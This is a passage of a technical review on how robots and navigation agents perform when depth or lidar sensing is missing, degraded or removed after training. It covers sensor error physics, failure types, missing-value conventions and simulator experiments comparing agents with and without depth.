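# How Robots and Navigation Agents Cope When Depth or Lidar Sensing Fails

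## What is range sensing, and how does a robot lose it?

Range sensing measures the distance between a sensor and the surfaces around it. Robots, drones, self-driving cars and simulated agents use range sensors to avoid obstacles, build maps and work out where they are. The most common types are depth cameras, which measure distance across a whole image, and lidar, which times reflected laser light. Radar and ultrasonic sensors use radio waves and sound instead, and laser altimeters measure distance in a single direction. An ordinary colour camera loses most of a scene's geometry when it projects the scene onto a flat image. Many navigation systems rely on a range sensor because it measures that geometry directly.

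All of these sensors fail in some conditions, and how much a failure harms navigation depends on the agent as much as on the sensor. An agent built without a range sensor lacks information about distances. An agent that learned to steer with a range sensor and then loses it lacks the same information, and was also never trained to navigate without it. Experiments can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of missing training.

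### How the sensors measure distance

A stereo depth camera contains two cameras a fixed distance apart. For each point in the scene, its software looks for the matching pixels in the left and right images. The sideways shift between them, called the disparity, gives the distance. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, write the relation as

z = fB / d

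where z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two cameras (the baseline) and d the disparity in pixels. Near objects shift a lot between the two views and distant ones hardly at all, so the same small matching error matters far more at long range. Differentiating the formula gives the depth error Δz that follows from a disparity error Δd:

Δz ≈ z²Δd / (fB)

For example, a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels and a baseline of 0.095 m, the spacing Intel gives for its D455 depth camera, has an fB of 60.8. Keselman and colleagues measured disparity errors of about 0.1 pixel on an earlier Intel camera. With that error, at 4 m the disparity is 15.2 pixels and the depth error is 16 × 0.1 / 60.8, or about 0.03 m. Doubling the distance to 8 m halves the disparity to 7.6 pixels and quadruples the depth error to about 0.11 m.

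A real camera's error can be much larger than the formula predicts, because the formula covers only matching noise, not calibration. Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces*, pointed a D455 at white plastic tubing and found an average error of 61 cm at 6 m, where the formula predicts about 6 cm. But Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, found that the error of their best camera, the ZED 2, stayed within 3 cm at 4 m. The formula is more reliable for estimating how the error grows than for estimating its size on a given robot.

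A structured-light camera replaces one of the two stereo cameras with a projector that casts a known infrared pattern onto the scene, giving the software something to match even on a blank wall. The geometry is the same as in stereo, so depth errors also grow with distance. *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015) calculates that on Microsoft's original Kinect, a one-pixel disparity error produces a depth error of 8.2 mm at 0.6 m and 51.1 mm at 1.5 m. Many robot cameras, including the D455, are hybrids with two infrared cameras and a projector that adds texture.

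Time-of-flight sensors work differently. They send out light and measure how long it takes to come back:

depth = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A wall 10 m away returns a light pulse after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Some time-of-flight cameras instead vary the brightness of a continuous light and compare the phase of the outgoing and returning waves. A time-of-flight camera lights and measures the whole scene at once, while lidar usually sweeps narrow beams across it with a mirror or a rotating head and measures it point by point. Lidar's error does not grow with the square of distance. The small lidar in the tests by Lötscher and colleagues stayed within 5 cm out to 8.5 m, although its error grew steeply beyond that. Their radar had an error of 10 to 15 cm at most distances.

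The agent receives range data in one of three forms. A depth image is a grid of pixels that hold distances instead of colours. Open Robotics' *Depth Images*, a standard for the widely used open-source robot software ROS (Robot Operating System), defines each pixel's value as the depth in metres along the camera's viewing axis. A scan is a list of distances, one for each angle, from a lidar that sweeps a single plane. A point cloud is a set of positions in three dimensions. Most 3D lidars output one directly, often with the brightness of each return, and software can compute one from a depth image and the camera's calibration. A learned policy (the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) often takes the depth image or scan as raw numbers. A classical planner first turns them into a map. *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with LIDAR using Path Planning* (Rahul,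 Sumukh and colleagues, 2022) describes the cells of such a map as free, occupied or unknown.

### Why readings go missing or wrong

An active sensor needs some of its own light to return, and dark surfaces absorb it. When Lötscher and colleagues replaced their white tubes with matt black ones, the lidar's maximum range fell from 10 m to 3 m, while the depth camera still reached 6 m and the radar 7.5 m. A dark surface reflects even less light back to the sensor when it is slanted. The Intel R200 depth camera could measure a white wall at about 6 m, but Keselman and colleagues estimate that it cannot measure the floor a ground robot drives on beyond about 1.4 m if that floor is dark and seen at a steep slant. Intel designed the next generation, the D400 series, to reduce this problem.

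According to *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (Zollhöfer, 2019), the sun's infrared light can saturate a structured-light camera until its pattern disappears, and time-of-flight cameras also struggle in strong sun. Hybrid stereo cameras cope better because they can match the scene's natural texture instead. A purely passive stereo camera depends on that texture, which many buildings lack. A wall of uniform colour offers nothing to match and leaves a hole in the depth image. A repeating structure, such as a row of railings, offers several equally good matches, and the camera may choose a wrong one.

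Glass and mirrors cause problems for stereo, structured light and lidar. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that laser light may pass through a pane, bounce off it at an angle or come back only faintly, so that the pane never appears on the map. Depth cameras can also miss these surfaces. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) shows raw depth images with no readings on window panes, a glass balustrade and reflective floors, and in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) a stereo camera fails almost entirely inside an aquarium tunnel. Missing readings can at least be detected. *MIR-Depth* (2026) describes a worse failure with transparent objects, in which the camera returns an ordinary, non-zero distance that belongs to the background. A robot in front of a glass door then has what looks like a good measurement of the corridor behind it.

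Fog, smoke, dust and spray hide real surfaces and create false ones. Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and on the way back, by a factor of exp(−2αR) for a target at distance R, where α depends on the density of the fog. With α at 0.05 per metre, a target at 20 m returns 14% of the light it would in clear air, and one at 40 m returns 2%. The droplets also scatter some light straight back to the sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models this by placing a false lidar point nearer to the vehicle wherever the echo from the fog is stronger than the echo from the object. Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are much longer than the width of a droplet.

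Much of the loss happens inside the lidar, because a conventional lidar keeps only the strongest peaks in the returning signal. In the densest fog in *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that preserves the whole signal, the object was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the rays that should have hit one. For the other rays, no later processing of an ordinary point cloud can recover the object. Dust causes a similar problem. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a work vehicle whose lidar, when set to keep the strongest echo, produced a point cloud dominated by the dust next to it. Setting the lidar to keep the last echo recovered traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust, and because the dust returns were faint, many of them could be filtered out.

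Light can also reach the sensor by more than one route, which causes a fault known as multipath interference. *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022) attributes this to time-of-flight cameras lighting the whole scene at once, so that light from several surfaces lands on one pixel and the combined signal gives a wrong distance. At the edge of an object, the pixel may mix foreground and background and place a point in mid-air between them. Structured-light cameras tend to leave holes at edges instead, because parts of the scene there lie in the projector's shadow, as *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) explains. *All Weather Perception* (2016) shows a lidar version of multipath interference on wet roads, where returns appear to come from below ground level after the beam bounces off the surface.

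Mud, snow, ice or insects on a sensor's cover also block its light. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) found that droplets from a vehicle close ahead blocked the view of several lidars, even behind a windshield with an active cleaning system. One model avoided this because its whole housing spins and throws the water off. A film of dirt doesn't always block the whole view. *AVD* (2026) tested the lidar that a powered wheelchair uses to stop before obstacles, at distances of up to about a metre. The average yield of returns was 76.6% of the clear-air figure with a thin film over the aperture, 95.9% in mist and 92.6% in fine dust, and none of 2,025 scans lost the forward view completely. The targets and distances differed between conditions, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of mist or dust.

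A robot can also lose range sensing through hardware faults. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which defines faults for a driving competition, notes that single lidar beams can die when an emitter or detector breaks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds pulses from other vehicles' lidars, which create structured noise, and water in the housing, which can short-circuit the sensor. Even when the sensor works, its data can arrive late or not at all. If a drone flies toward an obstacle at 2 m/s using a depth image that is a tenth of a second old, it is 20 cm closer to the obstacle than the image shows.

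### Five kinds of failure, reported and unreported

For the agent, these causes produce five kinds of failure. Total loss means that range data stop arriving and do not resume. Gaps are pixels, points or directions missing from data that otherwise arrive. Noise means that readings arrive but are wrong, whether they scatter around the true distance or all err in one direction. Delay means that correct readings arrive too late. Intermittent loss means that whole frames or scans stop arriving for a while and then resume.

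A separate question is whether the sensor marks the bad reading as bad.

| Cause | What reaches the agent | Does the sensor report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall, passive stereo | Gap | Usually, as invalid pixels |
| Strong sunlight | Gaps, sometimes the whole image; noise | Partly |
| Dark surface, lidar | Gap | Only as "no return", as in open space |
| Glass or mirror | Gap, or the distance to something else | The gap yes, the wrong distance no |
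| Fog, dust, spray | Gaps behind, false points in front | The false points no |
| Multipath | Noise, mostly in one direction | No |
| Dead beam or dirty cover | Gaps in fixed directions | Often only as "no return" |
| Slow processing or network | Delay | Only if software checks the time stamps |
| Loose cable, dropped messages | Intermittent loss | Only if software notices the silence |
| Water damage, power failure | Total loss | Only if software notices the silence |

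Designers can turn some unreported faults into reported ones by making the sensor reject doubtful readings, but this leaves more holes in the depth image. The R200 depth camera applies a series of tests to each match and sets the pixel to zero if it fails any of them. It provides no measure of confidence for the pixels that pass. Keselman and colleagues put the camera in front of a scene too close for it to measure, where every depth value is false. The camera returned depth for 91.3% of the image with the tests off and 0.5% with the strictest setting. The strictest setting also reduced the distance at which the camera could return depth for 95% of its view of a white wall, from 7.0 m to 4.2 m.

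The fill ratio, a common measure of depth camera quality, reflects missing depth readings but not wrong ones. NIST's *depth camera image quality definition and measurement* defines it as the percentage of pixels with a non-zero depth, and rates more than 99% as good and less than 98% as poor on a flat test target. A camera that measures the corridor behind a glass door instead of the door still has an excellent fill ratio. Lidar has no similarly simple measure. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) points out that smoke and dust change the number, density and brightness of the returns, but so do the shape of a tunnel, the material of its walls and the robot's own motion.

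### What a missing reading looks like in the data

When a reading is missing, software has to put some number in its place, and the choice of number can matter as much as the fault. A zero in a depth image might mean that an object is pressed against the lens, so the robot should stop. On another device, it might mean that the beam hit nothing and the way is clear, so the robot can carry on. Or it might mean that the sensor measured nothing, so the space could hold anything and the robot should be careful.

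All three situations are routine. Stereo cameras cannot measure obstacles closer than a minimum distance, which is about half a metre for the R200. Most of a full-circle lidar sweep may point at open space, where a null return is the correct reading, according to the *AVD* paper.

Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* describes the habits that used to cause confusion in ROS. Sensor drivers commonly gave an object that was too close a value at or below the minimum range, gave "no return" exactly the maximum range, and gave an invalid reading some value outside both limits, such as the maximum plus one. A reading at the maximum could therefore be a real wall at that distance or nothing at all. The standard replaces these conventions with three special floating-point values:

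- −Inf (minus infinity) for an object too close to measure
- +Inf for no object within range
- NaN ("not a number") for an invalid reading

Depth images in the compact 16-bit format cannot hold these values, so the standard for depth images uses 0 in that format to mark an invalid pixel.

The codes help only if every program that processes the readings handles them correctly. Less-than and greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a program that keeps readings between two limits will discard a NaN, while one that discards readings outside those limits will let it through. Older drivers don't distinguish between the cases the codes represent. ROS's *rep117_filter.py*, a short script that converts old lidar scans to the new codes, turns every value below the minimum into "too close" and every value above the maximum into "no return", although according to its comments either could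 be an invalid reading. If a scanner outputs infinity both for distant objects and for objects that touch it, a wall-following robot that touches the wall will register it as infinitely far away and steer harder into it.

A neural network learns what depth values mean only from its training data. If zero stood for a very near surface in that data, an experimenter who "switches off" the depth camera by filling the image with zeros is telling the policy that an obstacle is directly ahead. Filling the image with the maximum distance indicates open space instead. Neither is the same as giving the policy no information. One remedy is a validity mask, an extra input that marks which pixels or directions carry a real measurement. Results from tests with a missing sensor may therefore depend on the fill value used.

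### Tasks and measures

Researchers test navigation on a handful of standard tasks, often in simulators, where they can repeat the same journey with and without a fault. The simplest task is to reach a given coordinate. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues, 2026) uses this task for a drone in a room full of floating obstacles. The drone succeeds if it comes within 1 m of the goal, fails if it hits something, and times out if it does neither within 10 seconds. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds artificial faults to the agent's inputs, uses two other tasks: finding an object of a named type, and following a written instruction through a building. All of these tasks include obstacle avoidance, which is sometimes also tested on its own, where the agent only has to move without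 a collision.

The tasks depend on range data to different degrees. An agent looking for a sofa has to recognise one, and a depth image helps little with that. A drone flying among thin rods needs to measure distances constantly.

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. It doesn't account for the length of the agent's path, but SPL (success weighted by path length) does. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the agent took, capped at 1. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. Retention is the agent's score under a fault divided by its score without the fault. Jiang and colleagues average this ratio over all the faults they test.

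Suppose an agent makes four journeys, each with a shortest path of 10 m. With a working sensor it completes the first three, over paths of 10, 12.5 and 20 m, and fails the fourth. Its success rate is 75%, and its SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.575. With a faulty sensor it completes only the second and third, over the same paths as before. Its success rate falls to 50% and its SPL to (0.8 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.325. Retention is therefore 67% for success rate (50/75) and 57% for SPL (0.325/0.575).

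Retention can make a poor agent look good. An agent whose success rate falls from 10% to 9% retains 90%, while one that falls from 90% to 63% retains only 70% but is still seven times as likely to succeed. Retention therefore needs to be reported alongside the absolute success rates. Success rate also doesn't distinguish a drone that hovers until time runs out from one that flies into a wall.

A robot can sometimes drive well even when its range readings are badly degraded. Lötscher and colleagues also drove a model racing car around an oval track with black boundaries along one half, made of the material that had cut their lidar's range to 3 m. The car averaged 7.73 seconds a lap using lidar alone, and 7.69 seconds with a depth camera filling in where the lidar had no data. Adding radar instead slowed it to 8.01 seconds. The 3 m of range was apparently almost enough for such a small track.

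### Three comparisons

Studies of missing range data examine one of three cases, and their results are easy to confuse. In the first, the agent is *built without* a range sensor, so it trains and runs on other inputs, such as a colour camera. In the second, the agent learns to use the sensor, which is then *removed after training*, and it has to continue without retraining. In the third, the agent still receives range data, but the data is *corrupted*: noisy, incomplete, late or wrong.

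Subtraction can separate the effect of lost information from the effect of poor preparation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent with a depth camera reaches its goal in 90% of episodes, but in only 30% once the camera goes dark, and that a similar agent built without a depth camera reaches it in 80%. The total drop is 60 points. Ten of those points come from lost information, since even the agent that never had the camera does 10 points worse. The other 50 come from lack of preparation, and better training could in principle recover them without new hardware. The subtraction holds only if the two agents match in everything else, including the network, the other sensors and the amount of training. The effect of corrupted data is harder to divide this way, because a wrong distance can mislead an agent that would have done better with no distance at all.

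## How well do agents navigate when they are built without a range sensor?

An agent built without a range sensor can still navigate, but it usually does worse than a matching agent with depth when the task is to reach a place without hitting anything. Some agents without depth do just as well and others fail completely, and in one recent experiment adding depth made the agent worse. Most of the experiments below compare agents trained with and without depth, so the gap reflects the missing information and not the sudden loss of a sensor the agent was trained to use.

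### The Habitat comparison

In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained four versions of one agent in simulated copies of real buildings. One version received a depth image, one a colour image (RGB), one both (RGB-D), and a "blind" version received neither. Each had 500 actions to reach a given coordinate in an unfamiliar building and stop within 0.2 m of it. All four had an ideal GPS and compass, so they always knew the direction and distance to the goal and differed only in what they could see of the obstacles in between.

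The agents trained for 75 million steps by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewarded them for approaching the goal. Savva and colleagues then tested them on about 1,000 episodes in each of two collections of scanned buildings. The shortest route averaged 7.0 m in the Gibson collection and 13.2 m in Matterport3D.

| Agent's input | Gibson, SPL | Gibson, success | Matterport3D, SPL | Matterport3D, success |
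|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.79 | 89% | 0.54 | 69% |
| RGB-D | 0.70 | 80% | 0.42 | 53% |
| RGB | 0.46 | 64% | 0.30 | 42% |
| Blind | 0.42 | 62% | 0.25 | 35% |

The depth-only agent beat the RGB agent by 0.33 SPL on Gibson and 0.24 on Matterport3D. The RGB agent was only slightly better than the blind one, and its 0.04 lead on Gibson was smaller than the standard deviation of its own score across training runs (0.055). When Savva and colleagues extended training to 800 million steps, the four agents ranked in the same order, and the RGB agent still led the blind one by only 0.06 SPL on Gibson and 0.03 on Matterport3D.

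The measured effect of lacking a depth sensor depends on which agent serves as the baseline. On Gibson, the RGB agent's success rate was 25 points below the depth agent's but only 16 points below the RGB-D agent's. The second figure is the relevant one for a robot that normally carries both sensors. But the RGB-D agent did worse than the depth agent despite having all the same information and more, so its score must reflect how well it learned as well as what information it had.

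In successful episodes, the blind agents collided most often, the RGB agents less often and the two kinds with depth sensing least often. By staying close to the walls, the blind agents succeeded in 62% of the Gibson episodes, compared with 23% for a simple rule of heading straight for the goal.

### Depth as a backup for a faulty camera

Two years later, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) found almost no gap in a similar experiment, *ROBUSTNAV*. They trained RGB and RGB-D agents to reach coordinates in simulated apartments, also for about 75 million steps and with a GPS and compass. The RGB agent succeeded in 98.8% of 1,100 test episodes and the RGB-D agent in 98.5%.

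The episodes were probably easier than Habitat's. None of the shortest routes exceeded 9.6 m, while those in Habitat could be up to 30 m long. Savva and colleagues had also discarded most of Habitat's nearly straight routes, which reduced their share on Gibson from 37% to 10%. Both agents succeeded in close to 100% of the apartment episodes, so depth could improve the success rate very little.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw the difference when they degraded the colour image and left the depth image clean. They also tested agents that had to find a type of object, such as a television, without GPS or compass. The table gives success rates, with adjustable camera faults set to their most severe level.

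| Condition | Coordinate, RGB | Coordinate, RGB-D | Object, RGB | Object, RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Narrower view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Robot cannot turn one way | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

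When the lens was spattered, the RGB agent failed to reach its coordinate in two thirds of episodes, while the RGB-D agent was unaffected. Depth helped less in the object search, where the agent still had to recognise its target. It did not help the agent reach a coordinate when the robot could turn in only one direction.

The test favours depth because only the colour image failed. On a real robot, mud that covers the colour lens may well also cover a depth camera beside it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the RGB-D agent resisted the faults because it relied much less on colour. If they are right, the same agent could perform badly if its depth camera failed.

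### Recent experiments in which depth helps

Berger, Winter and Flohr (2026), in *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive*, adapted LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text, to plan paths for a mobile robot. Given an image and a goal position, the adapted model outputs five waypoints and the probability of a collision. Training penalised paths that passed close to obstacles, missed the goal or were jerky, and used no example routes. The researchers trained a depth version and an RGB version on the same 12 simulated environments and tested both in two new ones, with 168 goal points across four scenarios.

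In the two indoor scenarios, the depth version scored 0.94 and 0.92 SPL, and the RGB version scored 0.86 and 0.88. In the two forest scenarios, the depth version scored 0.94 and 0.89, and the RGB version scored 0 and 0.64. The RGB version often mistook shadows for obstacles and predicted collisions on open ground. On the real robot, a predicted collision probability above 0.5 ended the run. If the simulation used the same rule, false alarms alone could have produced the score of zero. The study reports one score per scenario and no error bars, so the small indoor gaps are less certain than the large forest gaps.

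*SignNav* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that follow the arrows on signs through large buildings such as hospitals. The agents learned by imitating recorded routes. In 800 episodes in four new buildings, the success rate was 77% with depth, 72% with RGB-D and 59% with RGB. The RGB agent often swayed from side to side.

The depth agent also received some colour, because every version was given a small colour image of the arrow. It therefore had the colour information the task needed, but not the colour of the rest of the scene. Its 5-point lead over RGB-D is a little over twice the standard error for 800 episodes, but Sun and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so another run could shift either score.

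Depth also helps in manipulation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, had a language model write control programs for simulated robots, try them out and revise them, without training any policy. They compared RGB-D with RGB on three tasks, one of them with two different amounts of practice:

| Task | Practice episodes | RGB-D score | RGB score |
|---|---|---|---|
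| Make toast | 16 | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Make toast | 32 | 31.7% | 7.8% |
| Hang mugs | 16 | 36.9% | 13.9% |
| Sweep blocks | 16 | 53.3% | 33.3% |

The average advantage was 17.3 points, though four comparisons are a small sample. The RGB version lost the software functions that depend on depth as well as the sensor itself, so the gap measures the effect of both losses.

The programs for making toast show how the model coped without depth. With depth, its program measured both ends of each toaster slot in three dimensions, calculated the tilt of the bread from three points on its surface, and rejected implausible measurements, such as two slots more than 7.5 cm apart. Without depth, the program assumed a fixed height for the scene and converted pixels to distances at about 1.8 mm per pixel. It then nudged the gripper until the target was in the centre of the wrist camera's image. This method recovers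 some of the geometry, but its constants may be wrong when the scene changes.

### Recent experiments in which depth hurts or is not enough

Ye, Liu and Zhou (2026) got the opposite result in *RAO-Nav*, on a different kind of task. Their agent has to find an object by the sound it makes, and the sound may stop before the agent arrives. Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts sound, images and text, identifies the object, chooses between candidate locations and decides when to stop. The researchers used the model without training it for navigation.

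In Ye and colleagues' tests, the agent succeeded in 39.2% of episodes with colour images alone. Adding depth images lowered success to 28.6% and SPL from 0.207 to 0.124, and increased the agent's average final distance from its target from 10.9 m to 18.4 m. The drop in success, measured over 1,000 episodes, is about five times its standard error, too large to attribute to the choice of episodes. But neither version was trained with its inputs, so the result shows how this model handles extra images rather than how useful distances are to an agent that has learned to use them.

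A camera can show a robot flat markings that a depth sensor misses. In *GaussGym*, Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues (2025) placed a goal behind obstacles, painted a yellow patch on the simulated floor, and penalized the robot during training whenever it stepped on the patch. The RGB policy learned to walk around the patch, while the depth-only policy walked straight through it because it was as flat as the surrounding floor. The paper shows the robots' paths but gives no success rates. A depth-only policy would also miss a pedestrian crossing or a painted lane marking.

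*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), a system that generates outdoor city scenes for training agents, adds little to the comparison. Its agents are language models that navigate using colour images and the bearing and distance to the goal. In 329 test episodes, the best agent reached a coordinate 27% of the time and found a named object 32% of the time. In a separate test, agents did better with RGB-D input than with text alone, but the text-only agents lacked colour as well as depth, so either could explain the difference.

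### Does the task explain the disagreement?

A robot uses depth to tell where it can move and colour to tell what things are. This explains the yellow patch and part of the result with the sounding object. Ye and colleagues attribute most of their agent's failures to wrong estimates of where the sound came from, which a depth image cannot correct. A separate controller also turns the chosen path into movements, so the model does little steering.

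But this division has exceptions. In the apartments with no fault, depth raised success in the object search by 4.6 points but did not improve success at reaching a coordinate. This is probably because an agent searching for an object also has to get around the furniture, and because success at reaching a coordinate was already near its maximum. The nature of the task can explain why depth did not help Ye and colleagues' agent, but not why depth did so much harm.

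The harm probably came more from how the depth data reached the model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra images made the input more complex and distracted the model from more useful cues. They tested only one way of adding depth, so their explanation remains a guess, but results from two other systems support it. Berger and colleagues also gave their model depth as an image, copied into the red, green and blue channels, but they trained small add-on modules to interpret it. Huang and colleagues left their model unchanged, as Ye and colleagues did, but it wrote code that calculated with the distances instead of reading them from an image. Depth helped both systems. The three systems differ in many other ways, so a better test would give one model the same depth data as an image, as numbers, and as an image after training to interpret it.

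### Do RGB agents overfit to colour and texture?

Savva and colleagues also attribute the weakness of their RGB agents to the large differences in how houses look. A network can learn the appearance of its training houses instead of a general way to find free space. Sun and colleagues similarly attribute depth's advantage to its being less affected by changes in lighting and texture.

In the sign-following task, depth agents led RGB agents by 19 points in the training buildings (86% against 67%) and by 18 points in new ones. If overfitting to the training buildings were the main cause of this gap, it should have been wider in the new buildings.

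In the Habitat experiments, Savva and colleagues trained agents on Gibson and tested them on Matterport3D. The depth agent retained 86% of its SPL, the RGB agent 87% and the RGB-D agent 76%. Only the RGB-D agent's larger drop fits the explanation that appearance is the problem. This is a rough test, because the Gibson test buildings were also new to the agents and the Matterport3D routes are longer. The forest results are the best evidence for a problem with appearance, because the RGB model visibly confused shadows with objects.

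A simpler explanation is that geometry is hard to learn from colour, even in familiar surroundings. Early in training, Habitat's blind agents outperformed both the RGB and the RGB-D agents, which suggests that the colour image at first made learning harder. Escontrela and colleagues trained their RGB network to also predict the three-dimensional shape of its surroundings, using the simulator's exact geometry as the target. Performance dropped when they removed this extra task. A robot without a range sensor can therefore benefit from distance data during training.

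### Perfect depth in simulation

Every scored comparison above was run in a simulator, where depth images usually lack the holes and errors of a real sensor. Habitat's depth sensor was ideal, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately left theirs intact. The measured advantage of depth is therefore probably larger than a real depth camera would provide. Perfect depth cannot explain why depth hurt Ye and colleagues' agent, though, because that test was also in simulation.

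Two of the teams took their depth-trained agents into real buildings. Sun and colleagues found their robot's depth camera too noisy and limited, so they replaced its output with depth estimated from the colour image. Berger and colleagues used a real stereo camera without retraining their agent, and the robot reached its target without touching anything in 23 of 35 trials. These trials show that simulated depth can prepare an agent for real depth, but not how much better depth is than colour, because the team did not run the colour version on the robot.

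### Agents that follow instructions

Berger and colleagues' robot takes instructions in ordinary language. Its model uses the colour image to find the target, such as "injured person", then uses depth to calculate the target's position and plan a path to it. It located the right target in 31 of the 35 trials. Sun and colleagues' best agent similarly uses colour for the arrow and depth for the surroundings.

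On the sound-finding task, Ye and colleagues' agent, whose only visual input is RGB, succeeded more often than K-SAVEN, the best of the specially trained agents they compared it with (39.2% against 34.4%), although K-SAVEN took more efficient routes (0.234 SPL against 0.207). The two systems differ in their models, training and methods, so this comparison does not show whether a depth sensor would help an agent that had learned to use one.

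## What happens when the range sensor is switched off after training?

An agent that loses its range sensor after training often does worse than a similar agent built without one. In the clearest navigation experiment, removing depth cut the success rate from 88.2% to 26.1%. Slightly more than half of that drop occurred because the agent had not been prepared for the loss, and better training recovered that portion. Other robots lost only a few points when their lidar was switched off, sometimes because they had made little use of it.

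### Losing depth while tracking one's own position

Savva and colleagues' Habitat agents could rely on an ideal GPS and compass, but *Modality-invariant Visual Odometry for Embodied Vision* (Memmel, Bachmann and Zamir, 2023) removes both. Its agent receives the goal's position once, at the start, and must then update it using visual odometry, estimating its own motion from successive images.

At each step the agent moves forward 0.25 m or turns by 30°, but the simulated motors are imprecise, so the real movement differs from the command. The odometry model compares the images from before and after the movement and outputs an estimated rotation R and translation t. The agent then updates the goal's position g, measured relative to itself:

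g(new) = R g(old) + t

Errors add up from step to step. If the goal is 5 m away and the rotation estimates are off by 4° in total, the agent's estimate of the goal's position is off by about 0.35 m. An episode counts as a success only if the agent stops within 0.36 m of the goal.

The odometry model is a transformer, a network that processes lists of any length, whose items are called tokens. It cuts the colour and depth images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token. One more token encodes the command. To remove a sensor, the experimenter leaves its tokens off the list, so the model needs no filler value for the missing data.

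Memmel and colleagues started from a network already trained on colour images, depth images and object labels, and trained several versions of it on 250,000 pairs of observations. One version always received both colour and depth. Another received colour, depth or both, chosen at random for each training batch, which is a form of sensor dropout. The proportions are equal thirds in the paper's description of the method, but 20%, 30% and 50% in its results.

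They then tested every version in 14 unfamiliar buildings:

| Odometry model trained on | Input in the test | Success | SPL | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB only | RGB | 59.3% | 0.454 | 0.66 m |
| Depth only | Depth | 93.3% | 0.717 | 0.38 m |
| Both, always | Both | 88.2% | 0.679 | 0.42 m |
| Both, always | RGB (depth removed) | 26.1% | 0.200 | 1.48 m |
| Both, always | Depth (RGB removed) | 75.9% | 0.585 | 0.60 m |
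| Random mix | Both | 92.6% | 0.706 | 0.41 m |
| Random mix | RGB (depth removed) | 60.9% | 0.472 | 0.72 m |
| Random mix | Depth (RGB removed) | 91.0% | 0.694 | 0.37 m |
| Earlier convolutional model | Both | 64.5% | 0.489 | 0.85 m |
| Earlier convolutional model | Either one removed | 0.0% | 0.000 | 3.99 m |

Without depth, the success rate of the model always trained with both inputs fell by 62.1 points, from 88.2% to 26.1%. A model trained on RGB alone reached 59.3%, so 28.9 points of the drop come from losing the information in depth. The other 33.2 come from the model not being trained to work without it. The model trained on the random mix supports this split, because it reached 60.9% without depth, about the same as the RGB-only model. That was still 31.7 points below its own score with both inputs, so training on the mix prepared the model for missing depth but did little to make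 up for the lost information.

The same subtraction gives an odd result for colour. Removing colour after training lowered the score by 12.3 points, yet a model trained on depth alone scored higher (93.3%) than the one trained on both. On this measure, the agent's score fell because it had learned to depend on colour, not because it lost useful information.

Depth matters so much here because a plain wall looks much the same in a colour image before and after the agent moves, but its distance changes. Even so, the agent that lost depth ended only 1.48 m from its goal on average, so many of its failures must have been near misses caused by drift.

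The convolutional model's zero should be read with more caution, because this kind of network requires a fixed number of input channels and cannot run if one is missing. Its scores are the same whichever sensor is removed, and identical to those of a "blind" model that receives neither images nor commands. The zero therefore seems to represent an agent that cannot update its goal at all, so it does not show how a convolutional network reacts to a blank depth image.

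The experiment also only partly simulates a broken depth camera, because Memmel and colleagues removed depth only from the odometry model. The separate policy that chooses the agent's movements still received a depth image. If the camera failed, the agent would lose both inputs, and the result would probably be worse than 26.1%. For the same reason, the 60.9% does not show that the complete robot could manage without depth.

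### Losing lidar while steering

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) removed the range sensor from the steering policy. Its network, FLYNN-LiDAR, extends the one in *FLYNN* (Wang and Chen, 2026), which copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. In the original network, camera pixels feed the neurons that serve the fly's eyes, other inputs carry touch signals and the direction of the goal, and the neurons that carry commands out of the brain set the robot's speed and heading.

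The extension adds a flat lidar scan of 32 rays, covering 270° out to 8 m. The scan feeds into 37 neurons that, in the fly, sense vibrations of bristles on the head. The connections from rays to neurons are fixed, and the network learns only a single number, the signal's strength.

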